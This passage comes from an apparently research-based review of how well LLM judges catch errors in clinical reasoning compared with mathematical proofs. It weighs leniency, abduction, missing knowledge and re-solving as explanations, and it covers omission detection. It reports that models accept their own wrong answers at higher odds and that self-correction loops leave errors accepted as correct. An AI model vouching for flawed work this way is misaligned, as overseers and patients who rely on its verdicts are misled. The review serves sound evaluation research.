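Leaving out the uncertain segments would also bias the comparison slightly against mathematics, because the thinly justified steps there would remain in the error group. But the calculation shows how much the size of the gap depends on a breakdown that Kohli and colleagues could publish from data they already have.

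### Different authors, different graders

The clinical traces came from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model with 4 billion parameters, while the proofs came from some of the best models of 2025. This might make the clinical mistakes easier to catch, since Pandit and colleagues found that judges caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4 more readily than mistakes by the two stronger models whose work they judged. But a small model may also write more vague text and make fewer outright mistakes, which could make judging harder because the clinical prompt doesn't mention vague text. The experiment can't separate the effect of the model that wrote the reasoning from the effect of the subject.

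The model that wrote the traces is also a smaller member of the same family as Qwen3-30B, the judge that showed no clinical discrimination at all. Language models sometimes favour text that resembles their own, which may have affected Qwen3-30B's scores. This can't be the main explanation, since gpt-oss-20B is from a different family and did almost as badly on the same traces.

Most of the judges are small or low-cost versions of larger models, as names like "mini" and "Flash-Lite" suggest. Kohli and colleagues also limited the judges they reached online to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for the prompt and answer together. That is tight for an olympiad proof and a critique of each step, while a clinical trace averages only about 300 words. The limit therefore probably lowered the mathematics scores more, and the true gap between mathematics and clinical scores for those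 judges may be larger than the measured one.

Part of the difference may also come from the labels. Hard2Verify had official solutions, and its labels went through three rounds of review. Two physicians labelled UroReason, which has no reference answers or reported agreement rate and covers only one specialty. Labelling mistakes make any judge look worse. If a share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong at random, the measured J equals the true J multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). If 14% of the clinical labels were wrong in this way and none of the mathematical ones were, labelling mistakes would explain all of Sonnet 4.6's drop.

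That rate is plausible. Two sets of physicians who independently labelled steps for Zheng and colleagues disagreed on 15% of them, even though the errors in those chains were planted. If both sets made mistakes, each set's own error rate would be lower than 15%. But label errors could explain gpt-oss-120B's drop only if about a third of UroReason's labels were wrong, and no error rate below 50% would explain Qwen3-30B's drop.

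The weaker open models clearly did worse on the clinical cases, by a margin too large for any one of these differences to explain easily. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the best two clinical judges, had a drop small enough that the prompt, the uncertain label or a moderate number of labelling mistakes could explain it.

### Weak judges accepted bad mathematics too

Judges also accept too many wrong steps in mathematics. When Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on Hard2Verify in 2025, the weaker ones accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.09. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better, accepting 98% and 86%. These results are similar to gpt-oss-20B's on clinical reasoning.

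In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, accepted both steps. Each step contained something true but went further than what the model had shown, which is close to what physicians meant by "overconfident" or "partly true".

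In mathematics, stronger models mostly overcame the tendency to accept wrong steps. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and rejected 79% of the wrong ones, for a balanced F1 of about 86. Between the weak and strong judges that Pandit and colleagues tested, specificity (the share of wrong steps rejected) rose from near zero to almost 80%, while sensitivity (the share of correct steps accepted) hardly changed. Judges that were better at solving hard problems themselves generally ranked higher, which suggests that a judge needs a certain level of skill in a subject before it can find the mistakes.

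Results from 2026 are similar. Wang and colleagues tested newer judges on all 200 solutions at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced F1, at 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Sonnet 4.6 (71.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5). Kohli and colleagues tested the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 67.9 on their sample.

Three of Kohli and colleagues' judges also appear in Wang and colleagues' later study, so the mathematics half of the experiment can be checked. J calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures is 0.48 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.44 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.33 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.43, 0.49 and 0.34 from Kohli and colleagues' figures. The results agree well, considering that the prompt and settings were different. The clinical half has not been checked in this way, and there are no comparable results yet for stronger judges on UroReason.

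Judges can also find more errors in mathematics than a single pass shows. Wang and colleagues ran three copies of gpt-oss-120B on the same solutions and had them debate their findings. The share of wrong steps they caught rose from a little over half to 79%, and balanced F1 rose from at most 69 to 82. Most of the gain came from pooling the separate readings, since each copy found mistakes that the others had missed. Similarly, in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini eight times and rejected any step that at least one run had rejected. This caught about 90% of the errors but also produced more false alarms.

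Majority voting works much less well. In Wang and colleagues' mixed panels, it lowered the share of errors caught because the judges seldom flagged the same step. Kohli and colleagues didn't try repeated runs, so nobody knows whether pooling runs would help on clinical cases. Pooling can help only if a judge notices a weak clinical step at least some of the time.

Good judges still do poorly on harder mathematics. The best judge in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a balanced F1 of only 65.1 on a set of advanced proofs when both its verdict and its reasons had to be right. Checking the reasons lowered the average specificity by 12 points, because judges had rejected some flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Kohli and colleagues didn't check reasons in either half of their experiment, so their specificity figures probably include some rejections of this kind too.

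### Strong judges do better on other medical tests

Several strong judges do quite well on other medical material, which suggests that medicine itself may not be the obstacle, though the evidence is mixed.

Zheng and colleagues tested judges on 6,500 chains of medical reasoning with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 82.5% of the erroneous steps, GPT-5.4 caught 79.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 41.5%. A rough calculation from GPT-5.4's overall score suggests that it accepted about three-quarters of the correct steps. Its J would then be a little over 0.5, higher than any judge's in either half of Kohli and colleagues' experiment.

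One judge, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, made the opposite mistake on this benchmark and rejected most steps, correct or not. It caught 86% of the erroneous steps but accepted only 16% of the correct ones in the same chains. Its J is about zero, as Qwen3-30B's was on UroReason.

These figures aren't directly comparable with UroReason's. The questions mostly come from existing medical question sets, and the researchers created the errors by changing a sound chain, for example by inventing a test result or removing a safety check. A simple rule for grading severity placed 97% of the altered chains in the top two of four grades. Planted errors like these may be easier to find than a vague sentence a model wrote itself. Zheng and colleagues partly tested this with 700 low-severity examples that left the final answer unchanged. Eight of the nine leading models they tested scored lower on these,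 but by only 1.5 points on average across the group.

Ghafouri's experiment is a closer comparison because it includes both gpt-oss models. It uses tasks in a simulated health record, such as checking a patient's potassium level and ordering a replacement dose. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges graded the correct and faulty versions separately. Each judge's score is how much more often it flags the faulty version than the correct one, which is J in another form.

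With the full record of the run, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.69, compared with a J of 0.08 on UroReason, and gpt-oss-120B scored 0.77, compared with 0.16. The other four judges scored between 0.67 and 0.81 with the full record. When Ghafouri showed all six judges only the task and the final answer, their scores fell to about zero, and together they flagged more than half of the correct runs.

The judges were best at finding errors they could check directly, such as a wrong patient, dose or unit. They did worst when the agent misreported a value from the record, where the average score was 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation identified a contradiction between the reported value and the record, so at least some over-acceptance comes from judges accepting runs despite finding the error.

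These tasks are short, the errors are artificial, and the record contains the information a judge needs to detect most of them. A urology trace that recommends "periodic monitoring" is harder to check because the advice is vague. But the same small model scores 0.69 on these tasks and 0.08 on UroReason, so medical subject matter alone is unlikely to cause the low UroReason scores.

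## Why does a weak clinical step survive a check that catches a wrong deduction?

A judge can find a tenfold dosing error by comparing the order with the patient's record, but this method can't reveal the fault in "no further imaging is needed" because no fact in the boy's case conflicts with it. This may be why gpt-oss-20B caught most of the health-record errors but missed most of the urology errors.

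Four explanations are plausible. Clinical inferences may be hard to refute because they are abductive. The judge may lack the medical knowledge needed to assess the step. Checking a step may require the judge to solve the case again, repeating the same mistakes. Or judges may be lenient about everything. More than one explanation could be true, but they predict different results.

### A weak diagnosis is usually compatible with the facts

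If a drug is prescribed at 10 milligrams per kilogram, a step that gives a 20-kilogram child 300 milligrams instead of 200 contradicts its own premises. A less obvious error is a proof that handles three cases and forgets a fourth. The proof may contradict nothing, but a judge can still find the missing case from the problem alone.

In diagnosis, unlike deduction, a doctor infers the best explanation of the known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) points out that a new fact can undo an abductive conclusion like this without contradicting any of the old facts. Once the new fact is known, a different diagnosis may explain the findings better.

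*The logic of medical reasoning* (Pietarinen and Stanley, 2025) describes a 54-year-old man with sudden, severe chest pain. His doctors first suspected acute coronary syndrome, a blockage in the blood supply to the heart. Imaging then showed an enlarged aorta, the body's main artery, and the diagnosis became aortic dissection, a tear in the aorta's wall. His family had a history of vascular Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder that weakens blood vessels.

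A small calculation shows how the diagnosis can change. Bayes' rule starts with the odds of one disease against another and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how often a finding occurs with the first disease divided by how often it occurs with the second. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* applies the rule to symptoms as well as test results. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation assumes that the man has one of the two conditions and that, among patients with the same condition, one finding doesn't make another more or less likely.

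| What the doctors know | How often it occurs in coronary syndrome | How often it occurs in dissection | Odds, coronary to dissection | Chance of coronary syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain only | – | – | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| The pain began suddenly | 40% | 80% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Family history of the vessel disorder | 0.1% | 2% | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Enlarged aorta on the scan | 2% | 80% | 1 to 80 | 1% |

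None of these findings rules out coronary syndrome, since a man with an enlarged aorta or a family history of a vessel disorder can still have a heart attack. A judge that checks only whether the diagnosis is compatible with the facts could therefore accept it in every row, including the last, where it is almost certainly wrong. The judge has to compare it with dissection to detect the error.

The statement "this is acute coronary syndrome" also becomes wrong gradually. In the second row it is probably true but stated too firmly, because the patient still has a one in eleven chance of an aortic dissection. That chance matters because the clot-dissolving drugs doctors use for some heart attacks can kill a patient with a torn aorta.

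A judge can't compare the two diagnoses unless dissection is on its list. The best explanation on a list may be wrong because the right one isn't there, a danger the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". When Pietarinen and Stanley give an example of what chest pain spreading to the shoulders may signal, they list a heart attack, pancreatitis and a clot in the lung, but not dissection.

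Many explanations often fit the same observations. One simulation in *GEAR* (2025) started with 17,835 machine-generated hypotheses that all fit the first few observations of a set of puzzles. Further observations eliminated some, but a fair number survived even four more tests. This is also a reason to be cautious about the labels, since a judge that accepts an explanation the physicians didn't favour may sometimes be accepting a reasonable alternative.

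The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways that new information can weaken an inference (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a scan showing a torn aorta. An *undercutting defeater* is only a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In the urology case, the fact that a varicocele can do harm without causing pain is an undercutting defeater. It shows that the boy's lack of pain is a poor reason to stop imaging, but not that his testis is small, so a judge looking for a contradiction won't find one.

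*Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* explains that clinicians test an abductive conclusion by working out what they would expect to find if the diagnosis were right, then looking for it. *Creative leaps in theory* gives the simplest version, in which a doctor can eliminate condition A if it should cause symptom X and the patient doesn't have X. A judge can't examine the patient, but it can check whether the trace compares the expected findings with the patient's actual ones. Jiang and colleagues build this check into their rubric. When interpretations compete, a response gets the top score for validity only if it explains why the evidence favours one of them. The prompt that Kohli and colleagues gave their judges doesn't mention alternatives.

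### Are models worse at abduction?

If abduction is what makes weak clinical steps hard to catch, judges should do worse on abductive steps than on deductive ones in the same clinical trace, and they should have similar trouble with abduction outside medicine. Nobody has reported the comparison within traces. The evidence from outside medicine tends to support this explanation, but most of it comes from tests of how models reason, not how they judge.

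In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) turned the same material into 216 deductive and 216 abductive problems. In an abductive problem, for example, everything that was in the bag is white and these balls are white, so the best hypothesis is that the balls were in the bag. GPT-4 solved 72% of the deductive problems and 42% of the abductive ones. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it solved 96% of the deductive problems but only 29% of the abductive ones.

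Without worked examples, GPT-4 got none of the abductive problems right when the correct answer was that neither hypothesis was a good explanation. This is only loosely similar to accepting a weak clinical step, because the tempting answer in those problems follows logically from the facts but doesn't explain them. The deductive half is a closer parallel, because there GPT-4 often treated a plausible explanation as proved. It made mistakes on 56% of the problems where nothing followed from the facts, but on only 6% after seeing worked examples. The models are old, and the researchers capped answers at 10 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

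Newer models also have trouble with some kinds of abduction. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 datasets. In one task, the models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns, and they rarely revised their first answer. That resembles a judge that sticks with the first plausible diagnosis, although the task covers only one subject and the models ran with private reasoning off or at its minimum. The paper also cites RECV, a 2025 benchmark of claim verification, which is closer to what a judge does. Models made more errors on it when verifying a claim required abduction from incomplete evidence.

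Some evidence suggests that automatic judges do better when asked to make the right comparison. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit criteria for the best explanation improved automatic evaluation of everyday explanations.

Kohli and colleagues had models label how strongly the earlier text in a trace supports each step. Clinical traces relied less on "entailment", where the earlier text establishes the step, and more on "implied" support, which the researchers treat as abductive. But they also told the models to use the "implied" label for a step that needs an unstated intermediate link, so some of these steps could be deductions with a gap.

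Abduction also can't explain every fault in the urology trace. It fits the diagnosis of varicocele pain fairly well, because the model briefly dismisses torsion, infection and the narrowed opening but doesn't compare the varicocele with any other cause of recurring pain. However, "no further imaging" is a recommendation, and it is wrong because of what doctors should do for boys with varicoceles, whatever caused the pain.

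### The deciding fact may be outside the trace

To reject "no further imaging", a judge has to know that a boy with a varicocele needs the size of his testes tracked. Neither the case nor the trace includes this rule. Many other treatment errors, such as recommending ibuprofen to a patient whose record lists warfarin, also break rules that aren't in the text. A judge won't find these errors by checking that the steps agree with each other, however carefully it does so.

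A reader of an olympiad problem can safely assume that it includes every relevant condition, which makes the judge's task easier. The encyclopedia's entry on defeasible reasoning gives the example of a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe, where readers assume that there is no bridge because the puzzle doesn't mention one. The entry uses the term *closed-world assumption* for the broader assumption that nothing outside the described situation will interfere. A clinical case may leave out relevant facts, and a judge that treats the urology trace as complete has no reason to check testicular volume.

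A judge may never have learned the rule that decides the case, or it may have learned the rule but not apply it because nothing in the trace prompts it to. Asking the judge a direct question, such as how often a boy with a varicocele should have an ultrasound, would separate these possibilities, but Kohli and colleagues don't report doing so. They say they chose paediatric urology partly because it makes up very little of language models' training data, but they give no measurement of this.

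If missing knowledge is the main problem, giving the judge the relevant rule should make it reject the segments that break that rule, without making it stricter about everything else. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a tiny experiment of this sort, in which a model diagnosed ten textbook cases correctly and did acceptably on eight of ten harder ones. In both failures it gave a confident diagnosis without enough evidence, and a human annotator had labelled one of them correct.

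The researchers then gave the judge the Alvarado score, a standard rule that adds up points for signs of appendicitis. A simple program, not a language model, looked for the rule's eight inputs in the case. If some were missing, it returned the range of scores the patient could still have. One case with an overconfident diagnosis had a range of 3 to 8, which is too wide to support a definite diagnosis, so the judge flagged it. Another case lacked a blood count but had a range of 7 to 9. Even a score of 7 counts as high risk, so the judge didn't flag it.

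Two cases are too few to show how well this would work in general. The rule both supplied knowledge and turned a question about plausibility into a calculation, and either could have caused the improvement.

Missing knowledge could also explain other results, including the poor performance of mathematics-trained reward models on clinical errors, but those models would also perform poorly if they struggled with abduction. Ghafouri's experiment with health records fits this explanation less well, because judges without the record became too strict. So missing information doesn't make judges lenient by itself. The difference may be that a missing record is obvious, whereas a judge that lacks a guideline may not notice the gap when reading a detailed case.

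Human readers have a similar weakness. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* reports a randomised experiment in which students spent less time on a case when it began with misleading information. The researchers attribute this to confidence in an early hypothesis and suggest that people who know less are more susceptible.

### Checking can turn into solving the problem again

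Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, you can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. There may be no such shortcut for checking whether a scan shows a fracture, so the judge has to read the scan again, and if it misread the scan the first time, it will probably misread it again.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with a procedure they call VeriMap. They used six small vision-language models, which read both images and text, and five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question. The same model then saw the image, the question and the proposed answer in a fresh session, and judged whether the answer was correct.

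On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. The paper's figures imply that they also accepted about 81% of the right ones, so Youden's J was only about 0.10, close to the scores of the weaker judges on UroReason. The three models with specialist medical training accepted 79% of their wrong answers, compared with 63% for the other three.

Jin and colleagues then had every model judge every other model's wrong answers without revealing who had written them, which produced 122,364 verdicts. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. The odds of accepting an error were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. For example, if a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, it would accept about 78% of similar errors of its own at an odds ratio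 of 2.32, and about 93% at a ratio of 8.53.

Some of this could be a general preference for familiar text. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers too. The preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference varied a lot between models. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally.

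Hiding the proposed answer is a better way to test whether it persuades the model. When the models answered the question from scratch, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, the fresh attempt was correct only 8.3% of the time. If the proposed answer were simply persuading the models, their fresh attempts should often have come out differently.

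The models used the images to some extent. When Jin and colleagues swapped each image for a very similar one, the models no longer accepted some of the answers. But 74% of the wrong acceptances remained, as did 80% of the right ones, so whether an acceptance depended on the image did little to separate good answers from bad. Marking the relevant part of the image didn't reliably help either.

A small experiment with 40 images tested whether models judge better when given the deciding fact. The question was, for example, whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of the image. The models returned a correct verdict 48% of the time with no extra information, 44% when given a true but irrelevant fact, such as the region's vertical position, and 57% when given the horizontal position, which settles the question. A model that has the deciding fact should get nearly all of these right,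 so missing knowledge can't be the whole problem for models this weak.

For all five models compared, false acceptance was also 22 to 34 percentage points higher on two sets of medical images than on two sets of general ones. Jin and colleagues present this as a reason to study medical images and don't claim that medicine causes the difference. The medical and general questions differ in more than subject, as do the proofs and the urology cases.

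These errors can persist when a model uses its own verdicts to correct itself. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, judged its answer, and used the verdict and explanation to try again. By the end, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but had been accepted as correct. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

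### Giving the model something specific to look for

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to avoid this repetition. It uses the same model for every step and rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted, such as a statement that a shadow is in the upper part of a lung.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now says the lower part. Without looking at the image, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "How high in the lung is the shadow?"
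2. In a fresh session, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It writes down what it observes.
3. The model then sees the written observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the original. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. If that isn't the original answer, the method withdraws the acceptance.

The competing answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote against the original. Similarly, a clinician choosing between two diagnoses identifies a sign that would be expected with one but not the other, then checks the patient for it.

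The most successful competing method, SGV, has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer. MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than SGV's. That figure matches the paper's results by model, but the results by dataset imply a drop of 19.4 points. The table gives averages over the six models. The shares of right answers accepted and the J values were calculated from the paper's figures.

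| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain check | 71% | 81% | 0.10 |
| SGV | 59% | 74% | 0.15 |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 0.20 |

MirageCheck roughly doubled the plain check's J, but only to 0.20, which is still low, and it also rejected many right answers. It used about nine model calls per question on the two datasets where the researchers counted them. When every method used nine calls, majority voting over plain checks accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%, so the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement.

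In the five-round correction test, MirageCheck kept accuracy at about 41%, where it had started, so self-correction no longer did harm but still didn't help. The share of initially wrong answers that led to at least one false acceptance fell from 88% to 43%.

The results were worst on MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions that is probably the closest of the five to clinical reasoning. There, MirageCheck accepted about 46% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, which is little better than chance.

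Image questions also differ greatly from text traces. A VeriMap answer is usually a short statement about something visible, so looking again can in principle show whether it is true. A urology segment may contain several claims and depend on earlier steps, and if the case doesn't give a follow-up interval, rereading it won't supply one. Jin and colleagues say that their method doesn't address questions that depend mainly on information outside the image, such as the patient's history or laboratory results. The UroReason judges were grading another model's work, so a preference for their own errors can't directly explain their scores, although they could still share the other model's mistakes.

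It would be easy to test whether checking turns into solving again by having each UroReason judge first recommend its own next step for the 40 cases. If checking does work this way, a judge that also advised the boy to skip further scans should accept segment 10, and a judge that advised an ultrasound should usually reject it.

### Are judges lenient about everything?

The simplest explanation is that language models tend to accept what they are asked to judge. On Hard2Verify, weaker judges accepted around 90% of wrong mathematical steps, and judges have also been lenient when assessing feedback on computer code. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions for which Phi-4 had accepted one answer and a different answer was available, then asked it to judge both. It accepted both 73% of the time. When the two answers were a plain yes and a plain no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

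Leniency alone does not explain why judges handle medicine and mathematics differently. If it did, they would separate sound from problematic segments about as well in both fields. The d′ values fit that prediction for Gemma 4 but not for most of the other judges. GPT-5.4-mini was also very strict with proofs, so not every judge is lenient in both fields.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether rejecting more answers was enough to improve accuracy. On one dataset, they randomly withdrew as many acceptances as MirageCheck had. This reduced the number of wrong answers accepted, but also the number of right ones. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 56% to 55%, whereas MirageCheck raised it to 64%.

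### Which explanations can present evidence separate?

General leniency is the easiest explanation to separate from the others, because it would change how often judges accept segments without making them worse at telling good segments from bad ones. For most of the UroReason judges, both the acceptance rate and that ability seem to have changed. Leniency is therefore probably only part of the explanation, though the two tests used different prompts and labels, which limits the comparison.

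Abduction and missing knowledge are much harder to tell apart, because the same clinical step often involves both. A doctor who doesn't know that dissection can cause sudden chest pain can't weigh it against a heart attack as the cause. Existing studies don't help much because they rarely sort clinical steps by type. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that none of its 49 studies separated diagnosis from prognosis, treatment and the coordination of care. A judge might do well on one of these and badly on another.

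The evidence that checking turns into solving the problem again is the most direct, because the same errors returned when Jin and colleagues hid the answer. But this evidence comes from small models and images, and a repeated error doesn't show why the model made it. The model may lack the relevant knowledge or never consider the right diagnosis.

Kohli and colleagues' 305 segments would be enough for a first attempt to separate the explanations. Each judge could grade the segments again with one change at a time.

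| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add the relevant guideline sentence | Missing knowledge | The judge rejects recommendations that break the guideline, and an irrelevant guideline has no such effect |
| Name the strongest rival diagnosis, with no new evidence | Abduction | The judge rejects more weak diagnoses but is no better at spotting bad follow-up advice |
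| Ask the judge for its own recommendation first | Solving again | The judge mostly accepts the errors that it makes itself |
| Tell the judge to reject anything doubtful | General leniency | The judge rejects many more problematic segments and few more sound ones |

For now, missing knowledge is the best explanation for a segment like "no further imaging", where a single fact about follow-up determines whether the segment is correct. Abduction better explains why a judge would accept "varicocele-related discomfort", a diagnosis that fits the case but is only briefly compared with a few alternatives in the trace. It is unknown how many of the 145 problematic segments resemble each example.

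## Do judges notice omissions and hedges?

Judges do badly on omissions in most of the experiments so far. To detect an omission, a judge has to work out what a good answer would have contained. The urology trace, for example, never mentions the size of the boy's testis. A hedge such as "may" or "consider" is visible in the text, but the judge still has to assess whether it is justified. The findings on hedges seem to conflict.

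### Incomplete advice to patients

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice when a chatbot's answer to a patient leaves out something important. These answers aren't reasoning traces, but they are hard to judge for a similar reason. An answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction reads just as well as a complete one.

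The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, a general-purpose open model, OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model with extra biomedical training, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Each model used three rubrics:

- *General-Likert* has three points and asks whether the answer omits anything of great or little clinical significance.
- *Analytical-Rubric* has five points, running from a critical omission that could cause serious harm to an answer that anticipates what the patient will need.
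- *Dynamic-Checklist* is a list of criteria for the particular question, and the score is the share of them that the answer meets.

The first dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers to 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed the omissions in each answer and graded their severity. An answer counted as incomplete if its worst omission was at least moderate, and 34% of the answers were incomplete. The second dataset is a filtered part of HealthBench with 1,281 conversations, in each of which a layperson asks one question in English. In this dataset, an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of the clinicians' criteria, and 77% were incomplete.

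The main measure was the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike Youden's J, which describes a judge at one threshold, the AUC covers every threshold, so a judge can't raise it just by becoming stricter.

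On MedExpert the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. On HealthBench it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, excluding one setting with a circular design. The best result came from GPT-5 Mini with the five-point rubric. It flagged 68% of the incomplete answers, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 37% of the complete ones. Biomedical training didn't help on HealthBench, where OpenBioLLM scored below Llama with every rubric.

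These judges would save clinicians almost no work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to review 90–92% of all answers, and reviewing a random 90% would catch as many. With a perfect judge, they would have had to review only about 31% of answers on MedExpert and 69% on HealthBench.

### Stricter judges that are no better at telling answers apart

DeLucia and colleagues also tried *few-shot prompts*, which include examples that clinicians have graded. These prompts also told the judge to search actively for missing information. The table shows how the results on HealthBench changed. The shares of complete answers flagged are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

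| Judge and rubric | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-point | 4% → 47% | 1% → 28% | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Llama, five-point | 27% → 68% | 9% → 47% | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point | 39% → 57% | 16% → 42% | 0.64 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 68% → 84% | 37% → 66% | 0.66 → 0.62 |

Llama with the five-point rubric is the clearest case. After the change, it flagged 41 percentage points more of the incomplete answers and 38 points more of the complete ones. Its threshold had moved, but its ability to rank the answers hadn't changed. Its F1 for incomplete answers still rose from 0.42 to 0.75, because most answers in this dataset are incomplete and flagging more answers of both kinds raises F1.

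Llama's AUC rose by 0.10 with the three-point rubric, although the paper describes the AUC as flat in all cases. Llama had flagged almost nothing without the examples, so most of its scores were probably tied and therefore useless for ranking.

The checklist setting on HealthBench, where the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93, was circular. HealthBench doesn't include ready-made scores for these answers, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 check each answer against the clinicians' criteria and treated the results as the truth. The judges then checked the same answers against the same criteria. The high AUC means that their results largely matched GPT-4.1's, and DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude it. On MedExpert, where the judge model had to write its own checklist first, the AUC fell to about 0.50.

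GPT-4.1's grades are also the labels for the other HealthBench results. Looking for clinically significant gaps is a different task from predicting whether an answer meets three-quarters of a list, so that mismatch could explain some of the low AUC. MedExpert doesn't have this problem because its labels come directly from clinicians, yet the judges did even worse on it. However, clinicians disagree with each other about completeness, which limits how well any judge could score.

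### Right verdict, wrong omission

A judge and a clinician can agree that an answer is incomplete but give different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues examined 8,725 verdicts where both found the answer incomplete. Their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases, overlapped in 45.2%, and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her about weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge's objection was that it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and a list of conditions that make weightlifting unsafe.

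This test was generous because a judge got a full match if it mentioned the clinician's concern anywhere, no matter how many other concerns it added. But GPT-5 Mini did the matching and was also one of the judges, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

When the judge passed an incomplete answer, its explanation did not mention the clinician's concern in 49–77% of cases, depending on the rubric and prompt. With the three-point rubric, few-shot prompts cut this share from 77% to 50%, but the share of explanations that mentioned the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27 points. When the judge flagged a complete answer, it most often cited a gap that the clinician considered inessential.

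### Are omissions harder to find than errors?

DeLucia and colleagues didn't test the same judges on wrong statements, so their results alone can't show that judges have particular trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares the two kinds of error. The researchers checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations, then made flawed copies with one change each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered something in 202. A judge read the transcript and scored one note at a time. It got full credit for scoring the flawed copy below the clean one and half credit for a tie.

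All eight versions of the judge, which used the same GPT-family model, scored lower on omissions (0.50 to 0.63) than on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94). Two of the versions showed a similar gap when the researchers switched them to a Gemini-family model. The best version scored 0.69 on omissions when the fact was completely missing from the note and 0.53 when the note still stated it elsewhere.

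Telling the judge to check for completeness mostly made it stricter. On a set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements and nothing was missing, the instruction raised the share of faulty texts the judge flagged from 88% to 97%, but also raised the share of sound texts it flagged from 53% to 73%. The AUC barely changed.

Judges probably miss omissions because the question "is anything missing?" doesn't direct them to any piece of text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could find deleted text outside medicine. They did poorly, but much better when placeholders marked the gaps. A judge of a clinical trace gets no such placeholders.

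A judge flags more of the notes with omissions when it lists the facts first, but it still misses most of them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one prompt had the judge write out what the transcript established and then look for each fact in the note. The judge flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. The best of the eight versions that gave a score flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. The list may not account for all of the improvement, because the new prompt also allowed the model to reason before answering, which the eight versions did not.

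Unlike models, human reviewers may not be especially prone to missing omissions. The paper cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the omissions. The comparison with models is loose because the task was different.

Omissions are harder to catch in the urology case than in the notes. Every fact missing from a note was in the transcript, so a judge could find it by reading carefully. For the boy with the varicocele, the case facts wouldn't be enough, and the judge would have to list what good care requires. The models had to do something similar when they wrote their own MedExpert checklists, and they did no better than chance.

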